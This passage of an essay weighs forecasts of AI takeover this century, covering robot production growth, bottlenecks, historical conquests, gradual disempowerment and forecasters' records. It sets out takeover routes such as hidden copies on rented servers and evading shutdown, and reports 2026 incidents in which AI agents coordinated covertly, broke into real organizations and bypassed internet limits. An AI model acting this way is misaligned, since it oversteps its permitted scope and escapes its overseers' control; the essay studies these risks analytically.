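He doesn't think slow adoption would make people safe either. If people created few AI systems, one that escaped could copy itself with little competition for server space, which he considers in many ways more dangerous.

The weak point in this plan is its reliance on money, because AI systems can get rich much faster than the world can produce what they want to buy. Someone with a trillion dollars in 2026 couldn't have bought a million humanoid robots that year at any price, because manufacturers were on course to make about 54,000. Large purchases of land, power equipment and machine tools also leave visible records. The Cold Takes argument therefore works best if people are already building those things for their own reasons. Karnofsky expects this. He thinks companies would use AI throughout the economy because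 it is profitable, and might let it operate large numbers of robots and vehicles. In his scenario, the AI systems mostly behave well in the meantime.

### How fast robots could multiply

The skeptics' case would be much weaker if robots could make more robots. Today, running more machines usually takes more workers, so a country can't double its output just by doubling its factories. If AI-controlled robots could do the work, the labor supply would grow along with the machines, and each generation of equipment could be used to build even more. Some researchers call this an industrial explosion.

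Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* describes an estimate of the growth rate based on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The tables show how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to produce more of the same goods. By this estimate, the physical economy could double about once a year if labor were free, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. The estimate depends on machines being able to do the physical work, which the skeptics doubt.

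Denain and Rivière instead start from existing factories and suppliers under human management, and they leave out robots that build robots. Their main constraint is the supply of precision reducers, gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs six reducers of one common type, and the world makes about three million of that type a year, so supply would currently limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry bought those reducers. The other constraint is the time it takes to build new factories, which is at least six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries.

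They then imagine that robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027, when manufacturers might be making 200,000 humanoids a year. By the end of 2030, they consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. The lower range implies that output doubles every nine to twelve months, and the higher one every six to eight. Growth that fast would not require superintelligent AI, but it would be easy to see. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 construction workers and at least as many operating staff. Chinese manufacturers shipped more than 97% of humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), so the Chinese government alone could do a great deal to speed up or stop production.

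Doubling every few months is much harder than doubling every year. Suppose a factory takes six months to build, and the only limit is how much equipment existing factories can make for new ones. Each factory would have to make the equipment for about one new factory a year for the stock to double yearly, almost three for it to double every six months, and about 11 for it to double every three months. Doubling every three months also means growing 16-fold in a year. The fastest of the wartime cases that Denain and Rivière collected, American synthetic rubber in the Second World War, grew less than fivefold a year. Tank production grew almost as fast, but only because the government could redirect car factories and steel from the rest of the economy. A stock of robots that had to provide its own steel and power could not draw on other industries in this way.

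The table shows why the doubling time matters so much. It gives the time 10 million capable robots would take to multiply to a billion. Ten million is about a year's output at the top of the plausible range for 2030, and a billion would be one for every five people of working age. The last two columns assume that people have a fixed chance each year of recognizing the danger and stopping the build-up.

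| Robot stock doubles every | Growth in 18 months | Time to reach 1 billion | Chance nobody stops it, at 30% a year | Chance nobody stops it, at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 64-fold | 1.7 years | 55% | 92% |
| 6 months | 8-fold | 3.3 years | 31% | 84% |
| 12 months | 2.8-fold | 6.6 years | 9% | 71% |
| 98 months | 1.1-fold | 54 years | Almost 0% | 6% |

The bottom row uses the recent growth rate of robotic arm production, which Denain and Rivière put at one doubling about every eight years. If the number of robots keeps growing at that pace, the skeptics are right that a lack of physical means would hold an AI back for most of the century. If it doubles every year, manufacturing delays the AI by less than seven years, which matters little for a forecast that ends in 2100 unless people use that time well. Anyone who bases a low forecast on scarcity alone therefore has to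 believe that robots will stay clumsy for decades, or that production will grow far more slowly than these estimates suggest.

Energy would become a limit only late in this process. If a working humanoid used 500 watts on average, 10 million would need five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. A billion would need 500 gigawatts, roughly a seventh of the electricity the world generates. Generating capacity would then have to grow as fast as the number of robots. The AI's own data centers would add to the demand and need a reliable supply from the start.

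### Which bottlenecks could prevent a takeover

Shortages of robots, factories and energy would only delay a takeover, because people and machines can make more of all three. Slow laboratory work would also delay plans that need new inventions, since some experiments take weeks however clever their designer is, but an AI that could win with existing equipment wouldn't have to wait.

A delay can still prevent a takeover if people use the time to stop the build-up, and the last two columns of the table show how much depends on their chance of doing so each year. With yearly doubling, the chance that nobody stops the build-up is 9% if the yearly chance of stopping it is 30%, and 71% if it is only 5%. The 30% figure might suit an AI that hoards machines in secret, because satellites, tax records and suspicious neighbors make secrecy hard, while 5% might suit robots that people ordered, paid for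 and wanted. The skeptics' argument is therefore strong against a secret build-up but much weaker against ordinary commercial growth, which gives people no obvious reason to intervene.

If AI needed human workers indefinitely, those workers could also prevent a takeover by refusing to work, but only if enough of them refused at the same time. That is hard to organize when each worker fears being the first to refuse, and small groups have often ruled very large populations whose work they needed.

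The most direct way for people to prevent a takeover is to control the computers the AI runs on. As long as people can reach and disconnect those computers, the AI's skill at persuasion or trading can't save it once they decide to act. This protection is weaker if the AI has copies on hidden or rented servers. It also weakens as more services rely on AI, because switching off a data center that hospitals, ports and power companies depend on could kill people. People might then argue for months about whether the evidence justified a shutdown, and the AI could take part in the argument.

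## Would states, institutions and rival AI systems hold out?

Noticing a dangerous AI helps a government only if the government can still stop it. Low-risk forecasters expect that it could, because states, armies and companies have come through many shocks and would enter a conflict with AI holding nearly all of the world's power. They also argue that if AI improves gradually, there would be many systems of similar strength, so a misaligned one would have to defeat other AI systems as well as people.

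### What states have survived

In the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, Ike, a skeptic, argued that eight billion people have a head start over any AI. They have armies, intelligence agencies and corporations that all want to survive, and that could attack a misaligned AI through computer networks or with ordinary weapons. Ash objected to scenarios in which only the AI makes plans and people passively suffer the effects.

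This view has some historical support. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in about five years, yet England and France survived as kingdoms and were back at war with each other within a decade. But a plague doesn't try to take over the government, and states have a worse record against opponents that do. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up the last of Poland in 1795, and Poland did not regain independence until 1918.

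Blake, another skeptic, pointed to past alarms that came to nothing, including the "population bomb," the panic over Halley's Comet and the fear that computers would fail when their clocks reached the year 2000. Blake also listed nuclear war, while admitting that it was too early to judge that one. Blake argued that the world is too complex for anyone to keep track of, so theories that try to simplify it usually fail.

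Two of these cases are weaker evidence than they look. Programmers spent years fixing the date problem before 2000, so the quiet outcome partly shows that people respond well to a danger with a known deadline. Nuclear war may have been avoided partly by luck. Riley, in the concerned group, asked whether anyone really thought the probability of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was 0.1%. Getting through a few crises doesn't show that each one was safe, since a world that faced four crises, each with a 20% chance of nuclear war, would still have a 41% chance of avoiding war in all of them (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

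### Species that met a more capable rival

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting probability. The skeptics mostly used new technologies and earlier scares, while the concerned group used animals that had to live alongside humans. Teshi, for example, expected powerful AI to shape the planet according to its own aims, much as people, rather than other mammals, shape most of the planet's surface today.

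After humans arrived, Australia lost almost nine-tenths of its large-mammal genera (groups of closely related species), and the Americas lost roughly three-quarters or more. Africa lost only about a fifth. Researchers still dispute how much of this climate caused, but the pattern suggests that animals did better where they had evolved alongside humans for millions of years. This fits some skeptics' expectation that people and AI will change together and gradually merge.

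Skeptics can also point out that many of these extinctions took thousands of years. An AI might act much faster, but anyone forecasting only to 2100 needs a reason to expect that. Mammoths also didn't design humans and couldn't inspect or disconnect them, while people build AI systems and own the machines that run them.

Wesley, in the concerned group, thought that ordinary goal-directed reasoning by an extremely powerful system could leave people with very little control, as happened to other human species when ours emerged. During the study, one member of the group cut their forecast of existential catastrophe from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding evidence that the other species' fate was less bleak than they had thought. Nobody else in the concerned group gave historical evidence as the reason for a change.

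### Conquests by small forces

Very small forces have also conquered much larger societies. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a 2020 post by Daniel Kokotajlo for AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, covers three cases from the early 1500s. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers in 1519, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, a small country whose economy was much smaller than those of its opponents in Asia.

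Kokotajlo argued that a group can take over without first having more power than the rest of the world combined. He thought the Europeans had won from a far weaker position, mainly through better technology and strategy. If a group did need that much power, a misaligned AI would have to start with the resources of a great power or grow much faster than everyone else for a while.

Historians put more weight on local allies and disease. About 98% of Cortés's army came from local peoples, including the Tlaxcalans, who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. Smallpox reached Mexico during the war and killed an emperor. In Peru, Pizarro arrived just after a civil war over the succession, which an epidemic had probably helped cause. The Spanish sources are also biased. *The Aztec Empire*, an article by Gardiner in a student history journal, describes how they presented the conquest as a just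 war and the local people as childlike. Writers with that aim had reason to exaggerate how easily a few Spaniards outwitted an empire.

Kokotajlo answers that disease played no part in Afonso's victories, so small forces could win without it. He admits that he isn't a historian and that the three cases prove nothing about AI. He later read more of the history and said in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion had not changed.

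The objection that Cortés needed local allies to defeat the Aztecs suggests that a misaligned AI would be most dangerous when people are already fighting each other, because one side might accept its help. The Tlaxcalans beat their old enemy and won privileges from the Spanish crown, but they ended up under Spanish rule.

The Incas apparently knew little or nothing about what the Spanish had done in Mexico ten years earlier, while a government today could learn within minutes that an AI had betrayed its allies abroad. The Spaniards could also retreat to ships and colonies that the Aztecs couldn't reach, but an AI would have such a refuge only if it had copies on computers that people couldn't find or didn't dare switch off.

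The biggest weakness of Kokotajlo's argument is that he chose cases in which the small force won. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Afonso himself failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513. The three conquests show that a small force can win, but estimating how often one does would require counting the failures too.

### Does a complex world make people safer?

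Both groups in the study accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim is extraordinary. One group thought it was the claim that AI will end humanity this century, since humanity has existed for hundreds of thousands of years. The other thought it was the claim that people will go on living safely beside something smarter than they are.

Blake and Wesley argued about this in one of the study's video calls. Wesley compared the situation to a car with a stuck accelerator, no working brakes and an engine that keeps getting more powerful. The driver is still steering and hasn't crashed yet. Wesley predicts a fatal crash without being able to say exactly how it will happen, while another observer predicts no crash because there hasn't been one so far. Wesley thought the real question was whether the situation is stable.

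Blake accepted the comparison up to a point and said a crash wouldn't be surprising. But Blake likened forecasting extinction by 2100 to predicting that the car will crash "between mile marker 1 and 1.1." Blake was suspicious that this short stretch matches the lifetimes of people alive now, and compared this idea to the old belief that the Earth is at the center of the universe. On another platform, Blake had put extinction by 2200 at 4%, about 20 times the 0.2% Blake gave in the study for existential catastrophe by 2100. The two questions may have differed in other ways, but timing was clearly a large part of Blake's doubt.

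Wesley didn't insist on the deadline either, and agreed that only something extraordinary could end humanity, but thought a rival as far ahead of us as we are of chimpanzees would be extraordinary enough. Wesley then imagined aliens far more intelligent than people who wanted an atmosphere without oxygen. If Blake would expect humanity to survive them, the two disagreed about how hard people are to kill. If Blake would be terrified, they disagreed about whether AI would become such a rival. Blake didn't rule out either danger and expected any safeguards to be haphazard and only partly effective. Wesley couldn't see how those views led to a risk of one in a thousand.

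The moderator suggested that Blake was assigning most of the probability to futures nobody had thought of. Wesley asked why 99% of those futures should turn out well for people. Most random arrangements of the world's atoms contain no humans, so unpredictability alone is no reason to expect survival.

Suppose the futures people have already described have a total probability of only 10%, and 20% of those end in existential catastrophe. Even if every other future were safe, the total risk would be 2%, or 20 times Blake's forecast of one in a thousand. To get down to 0.1%, a forecaster would have to give the described futures a total probability of only 0.5%, or think that only 1% of them end in catastrophe. Either choice requires a reason beyond the future being hard to predict.

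Blake argued that people live under many different governments, have different bodies and react differently to disease and threats, so an attacker would need more than one method and more time. Blake added that complexity makes planning harder for the AI, whose untested plans can go wrong just as human plans do.

How much complexity protects people depends on whether something is working against them. Nobody can forecast the weather in Paris on a particular day in 30 years, but it will almost certainly be survivable because stable processes keep it within a range. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can't predict the moves either, but can predict who will win. Complexity helps people if AI is one more disturbance to a fairly stable society. It helps much less if a very capable AI keeps pursuing a goal that conflicts with theirs, because that AI can change its plan after each setback.

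### How the comparison sets the starting number

A rule named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates an event's probability from a short record. It adds one to the number of times the event has happened and two to the number of cases, then divides the first sum by the second, so the forecast is never exactly zero for something that hasn't happened yet. The table applies the rule to three possible reference classes. The list of ten technologies is invented to show the arithmetic.

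| Past cases | Cases | Extinctions | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries since our species appeared | About 3,000 | 0 | 0.03% |
| Technologies that people feared would end humanity | 10 | 0 | 8% |
| Other human species alive 100,000 years ago | At least 4 | All | 83% |

The top two rows both record complete safety, but one probability is 250 times the other because it rests on ten cases rather than three thousand. Neither is enough to determine what to expect from AI. Most of the 3,000 centuries contained no technology that could kill everyone, so they are weak evidence about this century. The ten technologies weren't agents, which limits what we can learn from them about an AI that pursues its own goals. The other human species disappeared over tens of thousands of years, so the 83% has no deadline and a forecast for 2100 has to be lower.

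Wesley concluded that because different reference classes give different starting points, a forecaster should at least doubt any very confident one. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 50% if AI is like a more capable species and zero if it is like an ordinary technology. This forecaster would have to give the species comparison a weight of 0.24% to reach the skeptics' median of 0.12%, and a weight of 40% to reach the concerned group's 20%.

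A skeptic who rejects the 50% might give AI a one-in-five chance of becoming such a rival before 2100 and, if it does, a one-in-ten chance of causing existential catastrophe in the study's narrow sense. The risk under the species comparison would then be 2%, and the weight on that comparison could be as high as 6%. So the skeptics' figure makes sense for someone who takes the comparison seriously but expects AI to arrive late or leave people alive.

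The superforecasters' 5% for the takeover step, from Good Judgment's review of Carlsmith's argument, is easier to defend than 0.12%. Someone who gives the species comparison a 10% chance of being right could accept the 5% even if they put the risk under that comparison at 50%, but they would need the extra assumptions to accept 0.12%.

### Many AI systems of similar strength

The other part of the low-risk case is that AI systems might limit each other. Stella, in the concerned group, summarized it most clearly. Most stories in which an AI kills everyone depend on it being far more capable than every other agent, including other AI systems. A superintelligent AI might still be unable to break into military computers if many systems almost as capable had an interest in stopping it. A large community of AI systems with different interests might also find it useful to keep existing laws and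 markets working. If AI improves smoothly, Stella concluded, humanity might avoid the danger by default.

Several skeptics expected AI systems to help stop dangerous ones. Kim thought that AI systems that wanted to survive would try to stop people from developing deadly new ones. James imagined an immune system in which some AI systems search for misaligned ones and others check the searchers. Another skeptic, when lowering a forecast from 0.3% to 0.2%, reasoned that a country's military AI, if kept separate from other systems, could act as a "firewall" if a commercial AI tried to seize power.

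This protection depends on the systems not failing together. Suppose there are ten equally powerful AI systems and each has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If their faults are independent, the chance that six or more are misaligned is about 0.015%. If the faults all come from a flaw in a shared training method, the chance that all ten are misaligned is 10%. A million copies of one model would probably also share its hidden flaws, so they offer protection closer to that of one system than of a million. Developers use similar methods and much of the same data, so independence is a strong assumption.

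Systems with different goals might also cooperate against people. METR's investigators found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had worked together in an attack on another company's computers in July 2026, although those agents came from a single developer. Similarly, competing European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa at the Berlin conference of 1884–85, and their rivalry didn't save most of the continent. But Ethiopia bought rifles from several competing powers, including Italy, and defeated an Italian invasion in 1896. Rivalry between stronger parties can therefore protect a weaker one that still has something to bargain with.

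One system might also pull far ahead. If capability doubles every year, a developer with a six-month lead has a system about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival. If AI research speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the system 64 times as capable. Capability can't really be reduced to a single number, and a shortage of chips could prevent the speedup. But rival systems that are evenly matched while progress is slow might not stay that way once it becomes fast.

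Vincent doubted that similar strength would be enough, because he thought attacking was easier than defending. An AI below human level in many areas might still dominate the world if it was extremely good at finding unknown software flaws and could copy itself. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws first, but they must protect many systems, while an attacker needs only one way in. Even Kim, who expected AI defenders, worried that a single mistake or one angry person could release a self-copying AI that nobody could track down.

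Defenders also need enough freedom to act. Stella argued that a safe system helps only if it can stop an unsafe one, and a system made safe by limits on its abilities probably can't. Giving it wider access solves that problem but increases the damage it could do if it were misaligned. James's layers of monitors reduce this risk as long as the monitors don't share the same flaw. The military firewall has a similar weakness, since the system guarding against a takeover would also control weapons.

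The handover of control to AI systems could be dangerous. One skeptic raised a forecast from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly because of a period when AI systems would be gaining control over people but would not yet be clearly superior. The skeptic compared this period to the "Thucydides trap," the idea that war becomes more likely when a rising power threatens an established one. Gradual progress gives defenders time to prepare, but it also lengthens this period.

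### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that a balance among AI systems might stop any one of them from taking over and still leave people without power. They think governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, spend, fight and take part. As AI systems replace people in these roles, institutions lose much of their reason to respond to what people want.

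About 85% of US federal revenue comes from taxes on individuals' incomes and payrolls, so the government loses money when many people can't work. If most revenue came from a few companies run largely by AI, the government could do well even while its citizens did badly, and the companies would have more influence over policy. They could use it to win favorable rules, which would further increase their income and influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect such effects to reinforce each other across the economy, culture and the state until people can no longer reverse them, even if no AI system plans this.

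Low-risk forecasters can reply that institutions already protect many people they don't need. Retired people receive pensions and courts protect children's rights, because laws, habits and family ties outlast the economic reasons for them. Voters could also tax AI companies heavily or give every citizen shares in them. But people who are needed maintain most of these protections today. Pensioners have working relatives who vote, and workers can strike. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and many women after a war that had depended on both. Nobody knows how long such rights would last if soldiers and workers were no longer necessary.

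One skeptic raised a forecast from 0.1% to 0.12%, partly because AI might become so useful that people couldn't do without it and would be less likely to restrict it. But the study's main forecast wouldn't cover a loss of control that left people comfortable, and Carlsmith's fifth premise would cover it only if AI systems had sought power in ways their makers didn't intend. A superforecaster could therefore give the takeover step a 5% chance and still think people will probably lose control gradually.

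## How the forecasters' judgment has been tested since 2022

Nobody can yet score a forecast that AI won't defeat humanity by 2100. But the people who made such forecasts also predicted nearer events, and some of those predictions can now be scored. In 2023 the skeptics named events before 2030 that would worry them more, and some of what AI systems did in 2026 resembles those events.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

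By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had resolved. They covered AI, nuclear and biological weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been at the 3rd percentile among participants.

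AI progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four results that came true. Three were scores on standard tests of language models: MATH (competition-style problems), MMLU (exam questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth came in July 2025, when AI systems achieved a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for high-school students.

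| Result that came true | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Rosenberg and colleagues note that the median superforecaster had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. These forecasts were ten and five years too late, respectively.

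Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, after underestimating it in AI. The superforecasters came closer on climate technology because they expected slower change, which had made their AI forecasts less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

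Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the recent trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

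This limits how much we can infer about takeover from a good forecasting record. A rule that always predicts no catastrophe gets every extinction question right until a catastrophe happens. None of the resolved questions involved a society facing a hostile AI, so a good record on them doesn't show whether a forecaster understands that situation or simply bets against unusual events.

A later survey, whose respondents weren't necessarily superforecasters, suggests that people can forecast AI benchmarks fairly well over a single year. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was about right for tests of difficult mathematics and AI research engineering, and fairly close for using a computer and fixing software. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking, the skill that mattered most in the incidents of 2026. The median forecast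 there was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents seem to have ignored the existing trend, and others expected companies to be reluctant to report high scores.

### What an error about capability says about takeover

The AI results are evidence that the experts understood AI progress better in 2022. The experts gave the four results between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying those ratios would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected, so the combined ratio is probably closer to that of a single result, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

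Correcting this error would have little direct effect on the takeover forecasts. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument already gave an 80% chance to its first premise, that people could build the relevant systems by 2070. Raising that to 100% would increase the product of their probabilities for all six premises only from 0.21% to 0.26%. The 2023 skeptics gave powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100, so raising that to 100% would increase their risk forecast by about a ninth.

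Earlier arrival matters somewhat more, because it leaves more years in which something could go wrong. Suppose a skeptic expects AI that could attempt a takeover to arrive in 2080 and thinks the yearly risk is constant from then on. If it arrives ten years earlier, a difference the size of the Olympiad error, there are 30 years of exposure before 2100 instead of 20, and the risk rises by half. If it arrives in 2030, the risk is three and a half times as high. The concerned group's final forecast was 167 times the skeptics', so arrival dates alone can't explain the gap.

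The error is more serious if forecasters also misjudge how fast AI improves once it is dangerous. Low-risk forecasters expect people to notice a harmful system, learn from it and contain it before a stronger one appears. Their low estimate for the takeover step depends on a long gap between the two systems. Forecasters who expected a result in 13 years and saw it in three may also misjudge the length of that gap.

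On the other hand, the climate results give some support to the skeptics' claim that physical change is slow. A takeover that needed new factories and power stations would depend on construction, which went more slowly than even the superforecasters expected. But two climate technologies are a very small sample, and nobody was building them as urgently as a government at war, or an AI with a use for them, might.

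The skeptics also said in advance that capability alone wouldn't worry them much. FRI asked whether AI would solve one of several famous open problems in mathematics by 2030. The median skeptic gave this a 20% chance, twice the concerned group's figure, but said that even if it happened, they would put the risk of existential catastrophe at only 0.12%. The skeptics also gave a 70% chance that AI would reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, compared with the concerned group's 65%, and their risk forecast again hardly depended on the answer. A skeptic's benchmark forecast can therefore turn out right or wrong without giving them a reason to revise their risk forecast, which rests on what happens after AI becomes capable.

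### How FRI scored the possible warning signs

Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to know which questions were most worth answering before 2030. Their measure, the value of information, takes into account both how frightening an event would be and how likely it is, because a forecaster may expect to learn nothing from waiting for a terrifying event if it is unlikely enough.

Call the catastrophe U and the possible crux C. The score is:

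Value of information = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

D measures how far a forecast has moved. For a new forecast p and an old forecast q, it is:

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is how much a forecaster's logarithmic accuracy score would improve on average from using the new number, if the new number is right. Because the score is logarithmic, a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than a move from 15% to about 15.1%, though both are about 0.1 percentage points.

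Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. She would raise her forecast of catastrophe to 28% if it did and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. With logarithms to base 10, D is about 0.0080 for a yes and 0.0027 for a no, so the question's value is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth about 0.217, so the question is worth about 2% as much.

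By this measure, the skeptics' best question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would in 2030 put the risk of AI extinction at 5% or more. It was worth 1.15% as much as an oracle to the median skeptic. The concerned group's best question, worth 2.43%, was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own risk estimates. Each person's own best question was worth more, about 5% for the median member of the concerned group and 10% for the median skeptic. Each group had only 11 people, so much of the ranking is noise. When Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly redrew their sample at random, most of the skeptics' questions changed rank.

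A question can also be informative without bringing two people closer to agreement. Blake, a skeptic at 0.2%, and Yael, in the concerned group at 22.9%, were the typical pair for the question about whether evaluators would find that AI can replicate. If evaluators did find this, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, widening the gap between them from about 23 percentage points to about 30. If evaluators didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4% and Blake would barely move, narrowing the gap to about 19 points.

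### The events that would worry the skeptics

The table gives the median answers to six of the questions. Without any of these events, the median skeptic put the probability of existential catastrophe at about 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics' chance | Concerned group's chance | Skeptics' catastrophe forecast if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% |
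| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger | 0.25% | 5% | 1.3% |
| AI intentionally and autonomously changes or heavily influences a democratic election | 0.3% | 2% | 1% |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage within three days | 3% | 17% | 0.25% |
| Developers try to disable or destroy a costly AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 30% | 0.2% |
| AI shows that it can deceive human experts over a sustained period | 5% | 15% | 0.22% |

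Some of these figures vary within the study. Rosenberg and colleagues also give 0.4% for the election and 1.5% for the risk after it. For the replication finding, the median skeptic's forecast in an appendix rises only to 0.25%, which is also the median from a quicker version of the question. The finding would therefore multiply the skeptics' forecast by either about ten or two and a half.

Even the larger increase would leave most of the disagreement in place. If evaluators showed that an AI could copy itself, get money and computers, and avoid being switched off, the median skeptic would still see only a 1% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe this century. The skeptics would therefore still doubt the later steps after proof that AI has several of the abilities a takeover would require.

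James, the skeptic who imagined AI systems policing each other, explained why. An AI might barely have all three abilities, it might never use them to harm anyone, and the finding would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Gus and Kim took the question more seriously. Both would have raised their estimates to 5%, Gus from 0.5% and Kim from 0.02%. Gus thought the finding would mean that people were designing AI systems that are hard to control.

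Ume, in the concerned group, would have become much less worried, falling from 60% to 3%. Ume thought a misaligned AI with these abilities would show them to its testers only if it was competent enough to survive in the wild, too weak to take over, and foolish enough to reveal itself. Ume therefore thought an AI that openly demonstrated them was more likely to be aligned. Soares similarly argues that few systems would be dangerous enough to do great damage and still weak enough to correct.

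The skeptics' figures also imply that nine-tenths of their risk comes from futures in which evaluators do not reach the replication finding by 2030. A 1% chance of that finding, multiplied by a 1% risk after it, contributes 0.01 percentage points to a total of 0.1. If 2030 passed without the finding, the median skeptic's forecast would fall only to about 0.09%. That makes sense for people who expect dangerous AI to arrive late.

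### The attack on Hugging Face and other incidents

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that attackers had broken into its systems between July 11 and 13. On July 20, OpenAI found that a large group of its own AI agents was probably responsible and moved to contain them. OpenAI published its account in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

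The agents had been taking part in a test of their hacking abilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), from METR's separate investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. The roughly 700 agents that joined the attack seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

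Similar behavior occurred at other companies and in other tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the models broke into three real organizations during tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. The break-ins dated back to April, and harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

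The UK AI Security Institute measured this kind of overreach in controlled tests. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without being asked, successfully attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The institute had turned off OpenAI's protections against hacking and every target was simulated, so the results show that the model has the tendency and skill to do this, but not how often the public version would.

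### Comparing the incidents with the criteria

The replication question requires METR, or an organization with similar aims, to conclude that leading AI models can make effective plans for copying themselves without direct human help, obtain the resources they need, and resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled setting. The evidence must come from real conditions or a close simulation, and the organization decides what counts as effective. If several organizations disagree, a panel of experts determines what most of them believe.

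The July attack is evidence about hacking and coordination more than about these abilities. Agents that break into a company do gain a kind of resource, access to its computers. OpenAI found a week after the attack ended that its agents were probably responsible, but going unidentified for a week is easier for agents than surviving the developer's efforts to shut them down. Sending messages to other agents also isn't the same as self-copying. METR investigated the attack, but the question requires a general conclusion about leading models.

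The UK AI Security Institute has tested replication more directly. *RepliBench*, which it published in April 2025, tests whether models can obtain resources, copy model files, run on new computers and keep running there. On 15 of 20 groups of tasks, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But models struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last, and the researchers concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat. Those models are now well over a year old, so the result is a poor guide to what systems can do in late 2026. It does suggest which steps are difficult, and two members of the concerned group had predicted that evading shutdown would be the hardest condition. Zoe pointed out that rented computers keep logs, which people could use to trace an AI's copies.

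Forecasters disagreed about how loose the wording was. Ash thought evaluators might declare the conditions met in an "underwhelming way," and Blake and Eve worried that safety organizations have reasons to exaggerate. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study made the opposite complaint. The reader argued that, on one reading, the shutdown condition would be much harder than the others for leading models to meet because they need specialized hardware, and compared the task to work that would take a team of human engineers.

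The recent incidents have little bearing on the question about two escalating disasters, because it measures harm. The first disaster would have to kill at least 10,000 people or cause $1 billion in damage within three days, and another within three years would have to kill 100,000 or cause $10 billion in damage. Falls in a company's market value don't count. A break-in could be a very worrying sign of how AI behaves and still not count toward these thresholds. The election question requires AI to act on its own initiative to influence a vote, which has little in common with breaking out of a test.

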